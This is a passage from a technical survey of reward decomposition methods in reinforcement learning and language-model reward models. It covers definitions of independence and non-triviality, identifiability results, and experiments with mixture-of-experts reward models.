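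Whether RD2 can separate the corners of the grid also depends on the state representation. If the input is an image and each feature covers one region, the corners have different features, so RD2 could separate them. Independence between features therefore depends partly on the representation, whereas independent obtainability depends only on the environment and the rewards.

Another reviewer asked whether RD2 would leave some components empty if there were more components than sources of reward. The definition doesn't allow this, since every component must have some information of its own. With three components in Monster-Treasure, the algorithm would have to find a third distinction even though the task has only two sources of reward. Lin and colleagues replied that using more than two components helped in environments with more than two sources, and they left a method for choosing the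 number automatically to future work.

The entropy approximations drew the most criticism. RD2 relies on the rule that multiplying a quantity by a constant c changes its entropy by log |c|, but on images its masks vary with the state. Lin and colleagues conceded this gap and acknowledged that L_div1 handles correlated features less well than L_div2, which may explain why L_div2 worked better on Atari. The NeurIPS meta-review called the reply "very helpful", although one reviewer remained concerned about the missing derivations. Because the losses are only loosely linked to the original definition, they are best judged by what they penalize and produce.

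### Orthogonal causal factors

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use similar masks to show which parts of the state lie behind each component's values. They want the masked state sᵢ of each component to have three properties:

- Sufficiency: the masked states contain enough information to predict the reward.
- Sparsity: each masked state reveals as little as possible about the full state, so training maximizes H(s given sᵢ).
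- Orthogonality: the masked states share as little information as possible, so training minimizes their mutual information I(sᵢ; sⱼ).

Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In Monster-Treasure, the intended sub-states both include the agent's position, so they share 1 unit of information. In the all-in-one split, one sub-state is empty, so the two share none. The all-in-one split also does better on sparsity, with 3 units hidden in total compared with 2 for the intended split, and it predicts the reward equally well. Taken literally, the three properties therefore favor the trivial solution.

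Lu and colleagues warn that when the component rewards are not given in advance, training needs an additional incentive to avoid setting all but one of the masked states to zero. They suggest either maximizing the information each masked state contains about its own component, I(sᵢ; rᵢ), or minimizing the information it contains about other components, I(sᵢ; rⱼ).

Only the first suggestion, which corresponds to non-triviality, addresses the problem. A zero component gives I(sᵢ; rᵢ) = 0, so maximizing this quantity discourages zero components. The second suggestion, which corresponds to independence, doesn't help because a zero component shares no information with any other component, so the all-in-one split already achieves the lowest possible I(sᵢ; rⱼ). The training procedure that Lu and colleagues describe includes neither suggestion.

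R-Mask learns the component rewards from the total reward, while Q-Mask receives the true component rewards and learns only the masks. In Monster-Treasure, R-Mask's two components predicted rewards of 2.29 and −0.29 for reaching the treasure, and 0.29 and −2.19 for hitting the monster. For moves that earned nothing, one component predicted about 0.3 and the other about −0.3.

R-Mask's masks were less accurate than its rewards. Lu and colleagues measured the distance from the correct masks and counted scores below 1 as good. Over ten runs, Q-Mask averaged 0.51 and R-Mask averaged 1.91. R-Mask's treasure component still had access to the monster's position, so its mask would mislead someone looking at it, even though the predicted rewards were roughly right.

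### An orthogonality score with an unclear direction

The Atari experiments compare both methods with "Lite" versions trained without the sparsity and orthogonality losses. Fidelity is how often the agent chooses the same action with the masked state as with the full state. The fraction kept is how much of the state the masks let through.

| Game | Method | Fidelity | Fraction kept | Orthogonality score | Return |
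|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Q-Mask | – | 0.782 | −0.24 | 13.56 |
| | Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.468 | 5.63 | 12.17 |
| | R-Mask | 84.58% | 0.106 | 9.43 | 14.54 |
| | R-Mask Lite | 79.92% | 0.488 | 2.8 | 12.48 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-Mask | – | 0.00034 | 27.42 | 19.75 |
| | Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.826 | 41.06 | 29.94 |
| | R-Mask | 65.75% | 0.435 | −8.449 | 27.86 |
| | R-Mask Lite | 88.16% | 0.932 | 32.74 | 29.65 |

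Lu and colleagues describe the orthogonality score inconsistently. Their table caption says higher is better, but in the discussion they say lower is better and cite the score of 32.74 as a sign that R-Mask Lite's masks closely resemble one another.

The paper's appendix describes the score as the overlap between masks, but the printed formula adds the sizes of two masks and subtracts their intersection, which gives the size of their union. Neither quantity can be negative, so neither could produce a score of −0.24 or −8.449.

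A lower score is probably better, because that matches the description of the masks and the aim of reducing shared information. If so, the additional losses improved the score in three of four comparisons and worsened it for R-Mask on Gopher. If higher is better, they improved it only for R-Mask on Gopher. Either way, the losses helped R-Mask, the only method here that learns a decomposition, in one game and hurt it in the other.

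Q-Mask's masks seem to have collapsed on Ms. Pac-Man. They let through only 0.034% of the state, and the return was about a third lower than with Q-Mask Lite. The component rewards came from the game, so they could not collapse, but the sparsity loss seems to have removed most of what the agent needed to obtain them.

R-Mask had a different problem in the same game. Its masks for ghosts and energy pills were often similar, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the rule that Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. This rule breaks independence, because an agent has to collect one reward to reach the other, as in the corridor. Lu and colleagues say the dependence violates the assumption that rewards add up, but the rewards still add up, since the game scores pills and ghosts separately.

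Lu and colleagues also found that an agent's values can depend on the score displayed on the screen. They treated the scoreboard as irrelevant and trained the network to ignore it. The scoreboard matters for any definition of independence based on features, because a display that reflects past rewards can look informative about every component without causing any of them.

### Independence of control

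A further group of methods needs no task reward. *Independently Controllable Factors* learns features of the state and a policy for each one. It scores feature k by its selectivity when an action changes the state from s to s′:

selₖ = E[ |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ].

Selectivity is 1 if only feature k changes, and 0 if feature k stays constant while another feature changes. The earlier paper, *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017), uses the logarithm of selectivity, so a constant feature scores minus infinity. The later paper mostly maximizes the plain sum, in which one constant feature among several good ones lowers the total by only one point. Selectivity rules out constant features more reliably than nearly constant ones, because a feature that barely changes can still score 1 if nothing else changes.

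In the test with a moving square, the method used two features for each of the two coordinates, one for each direction of movement. The researchers had used a directed version of selectivity, which rewards only increases in a feature, so "left" and "right" became separate features even though each determines the other. In a harder test with two handwritten digits that the agent could move separately, selectivity alone was enough to recover all four coordinates from pixels.

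These features describe what an agent can control, which may have little to do with reward. In Monster-Treasure, the agent controls its own position, but the treasure doesn't move and the monster wanders by itself. A method based on selectivity could learn the agent's coordinates without representing either source of reward. *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that its method cannot account for changes the agent doesn't cause. Its experiments use only policies that look one step ahead.

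Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, extend the idea to longer behavior. A cumulant is any signal that an agent adds up over time, such as a reward. They call features optimally independently controllable if the best policy for feature i leaves the expected value of every other feature where it started:

E[φⱼ(s_t)] = φⱼ(s₀) for every j ≠ i and every time t.

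This differs from a low cross-value, the amount of one component that an agent collects while pursuing another. Suppose one feature gives 1 whenever a square is on the left, and the square starts there. An agent that moves a circle without touching the square collects 1 at every step, or 100 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. Grimm and Singh's measure would count this as strong dependence because the agent collects so much of the feature, but under the newer definition the features are perfectly independent because the agent doesn't change the square's position.

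Grimm and colleagues divide each of k features into m ranges and train one policy to reach each range. To solve a new task, the agent takes the action with the highest value for that task under any of these policies. Using the newer definition, Grimm and colleagues prove that the agent reaches any combination of ranges. It pursues whichever unmet condition is easiest, and because this leaves the other features alone, it never undoes the conditions it has already met. With 6 features and 9 ranges per feature, 54 policies are enough for (9 + 1)⁶, or one million, goals, where the additional option means that a feature doesn't matter. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks that require a particular order, such as cooking a meal.

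They tested this in a simple world with an agent and two objects that it could drag. One set of features was the true horizontal and vertical positions, and the other was rotated mixtures of them. Rotation preserves all the information, so the comparison isolates the effect of independence. With the true coordinates, the agent performed much better and could solve most tasks within about 50,000 steps. A standard agent that learned each task from scratch typically needed more than 400,000.

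The environment does not quite meet the definition, because dragging an object also moves the agent. The method worked anyway, even when it filled in many of its values by assuming perfect independence, so approximate independence may be enough in practice. But Grimm and colleagues supplied the coordinates themselves, so the experiment does not show that an algorithm can find such features.

### Other work from 2024 to 2026

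Other recent work applies independence to different parts of the problem. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) continues the search for independently controllable state variables. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides an agent's skills into components that each affect one factor of the environment. *SLAC* makes a robot's actions independent. It learns a small set of disentangled actions in simulation, identifies which ones matter for each reward term, and excludes the others from that term's value estimate so that the estimate does not pick up accidental correlations. The designer supplies the reward terms, so the method does not need to discover them.

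Methods for language models often fix the kinds of component in advance too. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha, 2026) divides the reward for an agent's whole attempt among a fixed list of subtasks, then calculates separately for each subtask how the attempt compares with others in its group. A fixed list doesn't guarantee that every component will receive a useful share of the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the part of a reward that depends on the prompt from the part that does not. *IR³* (2026) instead learns its components by splitting a reward model's score into contributions from many sparse features.

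### Which definitions exclude a zero component

Definitions that measure only overlap tend to accept a zero component, because it cannot overlap with anything. The definitions that exclude it build a form of non-triviality into independence by requiring each component to have something of its own, such as exclusive information or a feature that changes.

| Definition | What it measures | Would a zero component satisfy it alone? |
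|---|---|---|
| Independent obtainability (Grimm and Singh) | Reward that one component's policy collects from another | Yes, if the zero component's policy collects nothing |
| Convolution (*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*) | Whether component returns are statistically independent | Yes |
| Divergence term (same paper) | Difference in total return after each component's preferred action | Yes, if its arbitrary action changes the total return |
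| No containment (Lin and colleagues) | Whether each component needs information that the others do not | No |
| L_div1 (same paper) | Mask weight that one component has in excess of another | Yes, if its mask covers something the others ignore |
| L_div2 (same paper) | Error in predicting one component from another's features | No |
| Orthogonality (Lu and colleagues) | Information shared between masked states | Yes |
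| Selectivity (*Independently Controllable Factors*) | Share of all change that occurs in the intended feature | No, a constant feature scores 0 |
| Optimal independent controllability (Grimm and colleagues) | Whether pursuing one feature leaves the others unchanged | Yes, if its policy leaves the others unchanged |

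## Do the two criteria single out the right decomposition?

Ruling out empty and duplicated components can still leave many decompositions. A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the criteria together fix it, apart from the order of its components. J_disentangled, the score that Grimm and Singh compute as own values minus cross-values, does not guarantee identifiability, because one can change the components in infinitely many ways without changing the score.

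### Shaping rewards that cancel

Potential-based shaping adds reward to a task without changing which policies are best. A designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If episodes never end and the potential is bounded, the term with γᵀ shrinks to zero, so the agent's total discounted reward changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever it does.

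For example, suppose an agent moves between two rooms, γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 in the left room and 0 in the right. The reward is then −1 for each step the agent stays in the left room, −10 for leaving it, 9 for returning, and 0 for staying in the right room. An agent that starts on the left and stays there gets a total discounted reward of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10, the same as an agent that leaves at once and never returns.

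Now give each component its own potential Φᵢ, with the potentials adding up to zero in every state. The shaping rewards cancel across components, so the total reward is unchanged. The score is unchanged too:

1. The value of component i from a starting state s₀ changes by −Φᵢ(s₀) under every policy.
2. Because the change is the same for every policy, the best policy for each component remains the best.
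3. With equal weights, J_nontrivial changes by minus the sum of the potentials, which is zero. Each component appears in n − 1 cross-values, so J_independent changes by n − 1 times the same sum, which is also zero.

In a version of Monster-Treasure that never ends, one could add the shaping reward from the two rooms to the treasure component and subtract it from the monster component. The treasure component would then contain a penalty of 10 for leaving the left half of the grid, and the monster component a bonus of 10 for the same move, although the task itself gives no reward or penalty for it. With two components, such changes have one free number for every state. An arbitrary function added to one component and subtracted from the other usually changes the score and can raise it without limit, but shaping rewards leave the score unchanged, so training on it would not remove them.

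The effect on explanations is limited. In any state, all the action values of component i shift by the same amount, −Φᵢ(s), so the reward difference explanation (RDX), which subtracts one action's values from another's, stays the same. The separate reward bars do change, and a component made up only of penalties could have positive bars for every action.

The result can fail if episodes end, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) makes a component's value depend on where the agent finishes, unless the potential is zero in every final state. Cutting rollouts short has the same effect. Grimm and Singh estimate values from 10 steps at γ = 0.99, which would leave about 90% of the final potential in the estimate. A learner free to add shaping rewards could then inflate its estimated score by giving each component a high potential wherever that component's policy tends to be after 10 steps. The argument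 also requires rewards that depend on transitions between states, whereas Grimm and Singh attach rewards to single states. Including the previous state in the current one removes this difference.

Their method avoids the problem because its components are shares of a non-negative reward, so shaping cannot add anything on an unrewarded step. On such a step, Φ(s′) must equal Φ(s)/γ, so at γ = 0.99 the potential grows by about 1% each time. If the agent can avoid reward forever from any state, as in the grid with a reward in each corner, a bounded potential must be zero everywhere. This argument does not work in a task that gives a reward at every step, such as a bonus for staying alive.

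Even with shares, the best decomposition may not be unique. The grid with four corners looks the same after a quarter turn, so if the starting states are spread evenly, dividing the corners into left and right scores exactly as well on the two criteria as dividing them into top and bottom.

### Why statistical independence is not enough

A similar problem arises in independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering unknown signals from measurements that mix them. ICA assumes that the signals are statistically independent. If each measurement is a weighted sum of the signals, and at most one signal has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, ICA can recover the signals except for their order, scale and sign.

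Independence does not single out the original signals when the mixing can take any form. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) explains how to construct one. Suppose we measure people's height and foot length, which are correlated. Let the first new variable be a person's percentile for height, and the second their percentile for foot length among people of the same height. The two percentiles are independent, because knowing the first does not help to predict the second. Starting with foot length gives a different pair that is also independent. By this test, any measured variable could be one of the original signals, which Hyvärinen and colleagues call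 absurd.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentangled representation learning looks for the hidden factors behind data such as images, ideally with one learned variable for each factor. They showed that two or more independent hidden variables can be transformed, in infinitely many ways, into new variables that each depend on all the old ones but have the same joint distribution. Both sets can generate the same images, so images alone are not enough to identify the true set.

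Disentanglement is still possible in practice under the theorem, but a method needs assumptions about its model and data that match the way the data arose. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick the good models without the true labels. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing the best of several training runs by an unsupervised score, as Grimm and Singh do, unless the score has proved reliable on similar tasks with known reward sources.

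Neither theorem is about rewards, but both matter most for methods such as *RD2*, which define each component by the features it depends on. If such a method learns its features from images, another network could fit the images equally well with features that mix the original ones. Independent obtainability does not depend on how the state is represented, so it avoids this problem.

### What restores identifiability

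More information or stronger assumptions can make the solution unique. Hyvärinen and colleagues review methods that use time. If the signals' statistical properties change over time, requiring independence within each segment of a recording adds many more constraints. Time-contrastive learning does this by training a neural network to identify which segment a data point came from, which requires learning how the hidden signals change.

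Another approach replaces statistical independence with a condition on how each factor affects the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) requires that small changes in different factors alter the observation in directions at right angles to each other. It proves that this condition, along with some technical ones, identifies the factors even if they are correlated, provided that every combination of factor values can occur. For example, a ball's position on a rectangular field can be described by two coordinates or by its distance and direction from the center. Every combination of coordinates is possible, but the largest distances occur only toward the corners, so this last requirement favors the coordinates. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also defines factors by how they act on observations.

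An agent can also get information by acting and seeing what changes. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) uses this to find the state variables that an agent can control separately. Its example is a lamp with one switch for power and another for color. The lamp may occasionally flicker or change color by itself, but the agent can isolate the power variable by comparing what happens after it presses the power switch with what happens after it does nothing.

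The method learns the probability of each next observation after an action a and after a special action a₀ that does nothing. It then takes the ratio of the two. Variables that a does not affect have the same probabilities in both cases, so they cancel, along with any distortion that comes from seeing the state as an image. The ratio therefore depends only on the variable that a changes. The paper proves that this identifies the controllable variables under four conditions:

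- The observation contains the whole state, in the sense that one can smoothly convert either into the other.
- Every variable responds to at least one action in a way that differs enough from its natural behavior.
- The learned model matches the true dynamics.
- In the learned representation, each action's effect appears in at most one variable.

The last condition is about the result of training, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will meet it, though the researchers conjecture that their training objective encourages it. In tests from pixels, they measured how well each learned variable predicted its true counterpart (1 is perfect) and how well it predicted the wrong variables (0 is best). The scores correct for correlations naturally present in the data. The table compares the method with the strongest alternative they tested.

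| Environment | Right variable, new method | Right variable, alternative | Worst leak, new method | Worst leak, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2D | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| FourRooms | 0.792 | 0.151 | 0.014 | 0.083 |
| Taxi | 0.635 | 0.532 | 0.348 | 0.526 |
| DoorKey | 0.494 | 0.402 | 0.709 | 0.457 |

The new method was clearly better in FourRooms, where the effect of an action depends on which way the agent is facing. Both methods mixed some variables in Taxi, where the passenger's position is linked to the taxi's because the passenger moves only inside it. In DoorKey, the new method's worst leak was larger than the alternative's.

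These are state variables, not rewards. The method also isn't designed to separate variables the agent cannot control, such as the position of the door in DoorKey. It assumes that an action's effect is visible immediately, whereas many rewards arrive long after the action that produced them. Actions can therefore help identify the features a reward depends on, but they don't by themselves identify the reward components.

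### What happens when the factors are correlated

Many disentanglement methods assume that the hidden factors are independent, and their developers have mostly tested them on datasets built that way. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 variational autoencoders to see what happens when this assumption is false. These models compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them.

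The researchers made two factors correlated, such as an object's size and viewing angle, and left the others independent. They then scored how entangled the two factors were in the learned variables, with higher scores being worse.

| Dataset and correlated pair | No correlation | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and viewing angle | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| dSprites, orientation and position | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
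| MPI3D, two joints of a robot arm | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

In Shapes3D, the score for the correlated pair rose almost fivefold, while the median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. When the two factors were strongly correlated, one learned variable typically followed their shared trend and another followed departures from it. The effect was much smaller in the other two datasets. Standard measures that average over all the factors did not reveal the problem.

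Träuble and colleagues also prove that assuming independence can hinder disentanglement. A model that draws its hidden variables independently generates every combination of them. If those variables were height and foot length, it would produce very tall people with tiny feet, which the data do not contain. To match correlated data perfectly, such a model must mix the true factors. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* has a similar weakness because it assumes component returns are independent.

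A little supervision corrected much of the problem. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labeled images, less than 0.02% of the Shapes3D dataset, to reduce the score for the strongly correlated pair from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even though the pairs preserved the correlation. A similar method for rewards would compare states that differ in one respect, such as the monster's position, which is possible in any environment that can be reset.

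Later methods drop the assumption of independence. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that the learned variables can occur in all combinations, even if some are rare. It reports relative improvements of more than 60% on common benchmarks when correlations change. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that mixing factors from different images gives valid results. When the researchers correlated one, two or three pairs of factors in Shapes3D, one measure of disentanglement fell from 0.837 to about 0.80, a drop within the variation between training runs.

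Correlation in the data is a smaller problem for independent obtainability, because a policy that pursues one reward alone can break the correlation. Tasks in which no policy can break it are harder.

### When one reward leads to another

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. So however widely the agent explores, its data will never include a ghost reward earned without a pill. Methods built for correlated factors may not cover this case. For example, *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) allows attributes to be correlated but requires that none cause another.

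In Lu and colleagues' version of the game, a pill gives a reward of 1 and each of up to four ghosts gives 5. Suppose there is a single pill, there is no discounting, and each policy stops when it has nothing left to gain. With separate components for the pill and the ghosts, the own values are 1 and 20. The agent pursuing ghosts has to eat the pill first, which gives a cross-value of 1, so the equal-weight score is 20. The trivial decomposition, which puts everything in one component and leaves the other empty, scores higher, at 21, as it also does in the corridor, where one reward lies behind another.

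Treating independence as a soft penalty rather than a strict requirement does not help here, even if the penalty is small. Grimm and Singh ask only that a decomposition meet the criteria as well as possible, but J_nontrivial is 21 for both the separate components and the trivial split, so the trivial split scores higher for any positive weight on the cross-values. The softened minimum that Grimm and Singh used in training, which gives more weight to components with small own values, reverses the order, scoring the separate components at 9 and the trivial split at about 0. However, it gives 84 to an equal split, because the halves have equal own values of 10.5.

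One could require every component to have some minimum own value and forbid dividing a single reward between components. These rules would exclude both the trivial split and the equal split. They would not single out the intended split, because putting the pill and one ghost in one component and the other three ghosts in another also scores 20.

Allowing components to share features is a better reply. The reward for eating a ghost depends on where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and on whether the ghosts are edible. The reward for eating a pill depends on where Pac-Man and the pills are. Both components need Pac-Man's position, but each also needs information that the other does not, so the intended split satisfies the definition in *RD2*. Lu and colleagues also call overlap between components "inevitable in many cases" and aim for independence only where possible. They list interdependent rewards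 among the limitations of their method, which often produced similar masks for ghosts and pills.

In Seaquest, the link comes from the submarine's need for oxygen. An agent rewarded only for shooting sharks still has to surface to keep playing, as does an agent rewarded only for rescuing divers. Their policies will overlap, even if the rewards have separate causes. Adding a component for oxygen would not solve this, because the components have to add up to the game's reward, and the game does not directly reward refilling oxygen.

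Whether linked rewards belong together depends on the purpose of the decomposition. If the purpose is to give an agent separate skills to combine, it might be reasonable to merge the rewards for pills and ghosts, since hunting ghosts includes eating a pill. But explaining why the agent took a detour to a pill requires keeping the two rewards apart, to see whether it went for the pill's own reward or for the ghosts.

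### How many components should there be?

The criteria take the number of components as given. On Grimm and Singh's four-corner grid, divisions into two, three and four components were all sensible. None is the single correct answer, because the corners are four places but could also count as one kind of reward.

Requiring too many components causes more trouble. If a task has only one source of reward, a second component must still carry information. In the Atari game StarGunner, for example, the second component came from dividing the screen into upper and lower parts. Lu and colleagues expect the main challenge in tasks with a single kind of reward to be finding "nontrivial meanings" for several factors.

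The table shows how the two versions of Grimm and Singh's score treat a surplus component. The single-exit task gives a reward of 1 for leaving, and the fork gives a reward of 1 for leaving by either of its two exits, A or B. The policy for an empty component stops immediately.

| Task | Decomposition | Equal weights | Softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exit, two components | Whole reward and an empty component | 1 | 1.19 |
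| | Two halves | 0 | 4 |
| Fork, three components | A, B and an empty component | 2 | 2.13 |
| | Two halves of A, and B | 1 | 4.78 |

With equal weights, the score favors leaving the surplus component empty, which is the right answer in both tasks. In the fork, the best possible score is 1 with one component, 2 with two and 2 with three, so it stops rising at the true number of sources. The softened minimum instead favors splitting a reward in half. Its weights protect a useful component from collapse, but they also create a duplicate when the extra component has nothing to represent.

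Held-out tests could help to choose the number of components if they hold out certain combinations. Ordinary new data is not enough, since a single component can predict the total reward on it perfectly. In Monster-Treasure, one could remove every step in which the agent meets the monster and the treasure together, train on the rest, and predict the total for the missing steps. Two components that each depend on one object would predict 2 − 2 = 0, but a single unrestricted network need not. If a third component does not improve such predictions, it is probably unnecessary.

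This test would not work for Grimm and Singh's network, which divides a known total and never predicts it. One could instead change the rewards and see whether the old policies are still useful, as Grimm and Singh did when they limited rewards to part of the screen. That tests the policies more than the meaning of the components, and in Pacman the results did not consistently show how many components to use.

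### Penalties that the data do not contain

A component can be zero in all the available data and still matter. Suppose a component is zero except when an accident happens, on average once in a million steps, and then gives a reward of −10,000. At a discount factor of 0.99, it lowers the agent's expected return by 1, as much as losing an immediate reward of 1. Yet a record of 100,000 steps, the length Grimm and Singh used to map their components, has about a 90% chance of containing no accident, in which case a test for non-triviality on that record would reject the component.

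Own value does not help, because it is zero for any avoidable penalty. Clipping negative rewards removes the penalty before the decomposition begins.

An obvious reply is to judge triviality on a wider range of states than the agent normally visits. Grimm and Singh already do this in principle, since they define a component as trivial if it is zero in every state and average values over starting states from the whole environment. In training, however, they draw starting states from the agent's own experience, which covers a narrower range. With a simulator, one could start the agent close to an accident, or reverse the sign of the penalty and train an agent to cause as many accidents as it can. If that agent collects a large penalty, the component is not trivial, even if the ordinary agent rarely encounters it.

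The wider test works well for a penalty that a designer has written, because its formula applies even in states that no agent has visited. But if a component is learned from data that contain no accidents, the total reward in those data never includes the penalty, and no criterion can recover it. The network will still output some number for states near an accident, but a non-zero output there may just be an error. The test is therefore useful for a learned component only if one also observes the true reward in the new states and checks the prediction against it.

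## Do the components of language-model reward models pass the two tests?

In Monster-Treasure, researchers can check a learned decomposition against the two known sources of reward. Nobody has a comparable list of what makes a chatbot's answer good. Developers estimate the reward for an answer from people's choices between answers, and several research groups have tried to split that estimate into components.

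### From preference pairs to reward components

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label for the response that someone preferred. A reward model is a network that gives each response a score r(x, y), and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

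P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter here. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *IR³* that, for a closely related training method, the data determine a reward only up to an amount that depends on the prompt. A component can therefore be trivial without being zero. For example, a component that gives 5 to every response to a cooking question and 0 to everything else carries information about the prompt, but it can never affect which response wins. A non-trivial component must score responses to the same prompt differently, in a way that helps predict preferences.

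Independence also needs a new measure, because researchers rarely train a separate chatbot on each component and so cannot compare own values with cross-values. Instead, they look at correlations between the components' scores, or at angles between vectors from the reward model's last layer. A language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding e(x, y), and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights form a vector, and any way of writing that vector as a sum of others splits the reward into components, so there are again infinitely many decompositions.

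### Experts that share the prompts

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, by Wang and colleagues, studies reward models built as mixtures of experts. Each of K experts scores the response, and a router that sees only the prompt decides how much each expert counts:

r(x, y) = π₁(x)r₁(x, y) + … + π_K(x)r_K(x, y).

The router's weights π_k(x) add up to 1. Each product π_k(x)r_k(x, y) is a component, and together they make up the full reward.

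Trained in the conventional way, such a model comes close to an equal split. The router gives every expert nearly the same weight on every prompt, and the experts mostly agree. Wang and colleagues kept the architecture and the data fixed and added three penalties to the training objective:

- The sparsity penalty is the entropy of the router's weights on each prompt. It pushes the router to rely on one expert at a time, much like saturation, where each state's reward goes wholly to one component.
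- The balance penalty pushes up the entropy of the weights averaged over a batch of prompts, so that every expert gets used. It is the counterpart of non-triviality.
- The correlation penalty is the average squared correlation between the experts' score differences, meaning the score each expert gives to the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. It is the counterpart of independence.

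With two experts, and entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1, the router's options look like this:

| Router's behavior | Entropy on each prompt | Entropy of the average weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 gets every prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Both experts get half the weight on every prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Each expert gets half of the prompts | 0 | 1 |

The sparsity penalty alone would accept the first row, and the balance penalty alone would accept the second. Only the last row satisfies both.

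The balance penalty measures how much each expert is used, not whether its scores distinguish between responses. An expert could receive a fifth of the prompts and still give both responses the same score every time. Training on the preference data discourages this, because such an expert would predict preferences no better than chance on its prompts and, with sparse routing, no other expert would correct for it.

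### What the penalties changed

To test on data with known structure, Wang and colleagues used preference data from Reddit and grouped the forums into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They trained five experts without showing them the categories, then labeled each expert with the most common category among the prompts for which the router gave it the most weight. Purity is the share of an expert's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its labeled category. Specialization is the expert's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all the experts on the same category. The results are averages over three runs.

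| Model | Accuracy | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 70.71% | – | – | – |
| Conventional mixture | 72.88% | 0.594 | 60.80% | −0.43 |
| Mixture with penalties | 70.18% | 0.010 | 84.76% | 5.56 |

The penalties removed nearly all of the correlation and lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with the conventional mixture. The conventional mixture's purity is less impressive than it looks, because an expert that ranked prompts at random would have a purity of about 41%, the share of academic questions in the test set.

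Wang and colleagues also report each expert's accuracy for one run with the penalties. The cooking expert was a specialist, with 68% accuracy on cooking and between 46% and 56% elsewhere. But the expert labeled "fiction" was the most accurate of the five on academic and professional questions as well as on fiction. The labels reflect where the router sends prompts, which isn't always where an expert is most accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to this kind of mismatch. The cooking expert's results also show that a low correlation can be partly due to experts doing badly outside their own area.

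Wang and colleagues then trained 27 versions with different penalty strengths, one run each. Five of them show what each penalty does, and a sixth shows a weakness in the purity measure.

| Penalties | Entropy on each prompt | Entropy of the average weights | Correlation | Purity | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.556 | 74.4% | −1.00 |
| All three | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 85.6% | 5.77 |
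| No sparsity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.126 | 49.2% | −0.07 |
| No balance | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.027 | 44.0% | −0.93 |
| No correlation penalty | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.782 | 43.2% | 0.06 |
| All three, sparsity doubled | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 92.0% | 1.35 |

Without the balance penalty, one expert takes every prompt. The correlation between experts in this all-in-one split is close to zero, so a test of independence alone would pass it. Without the correlation penalty, the experts share the prompts evenly but largely duplicate one another. As in the fork and the corridor, neither criterion is enough on its own.

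The last row has the highest purity of all 27 versions, although the model has nearly collapsed. Its entropy of 0.166 means that one expert holds more than 90% of the weight. Purity does not reflect this because it is based on ranking prompts within each expert, so an expert that the router almost never uses can still have a consistent top 50. These are single runs, and purity varies a lot between runs. Without penalties it was 74.4% here, versus an average of 60.8% in the main experiment.

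### What the experts' labels mean

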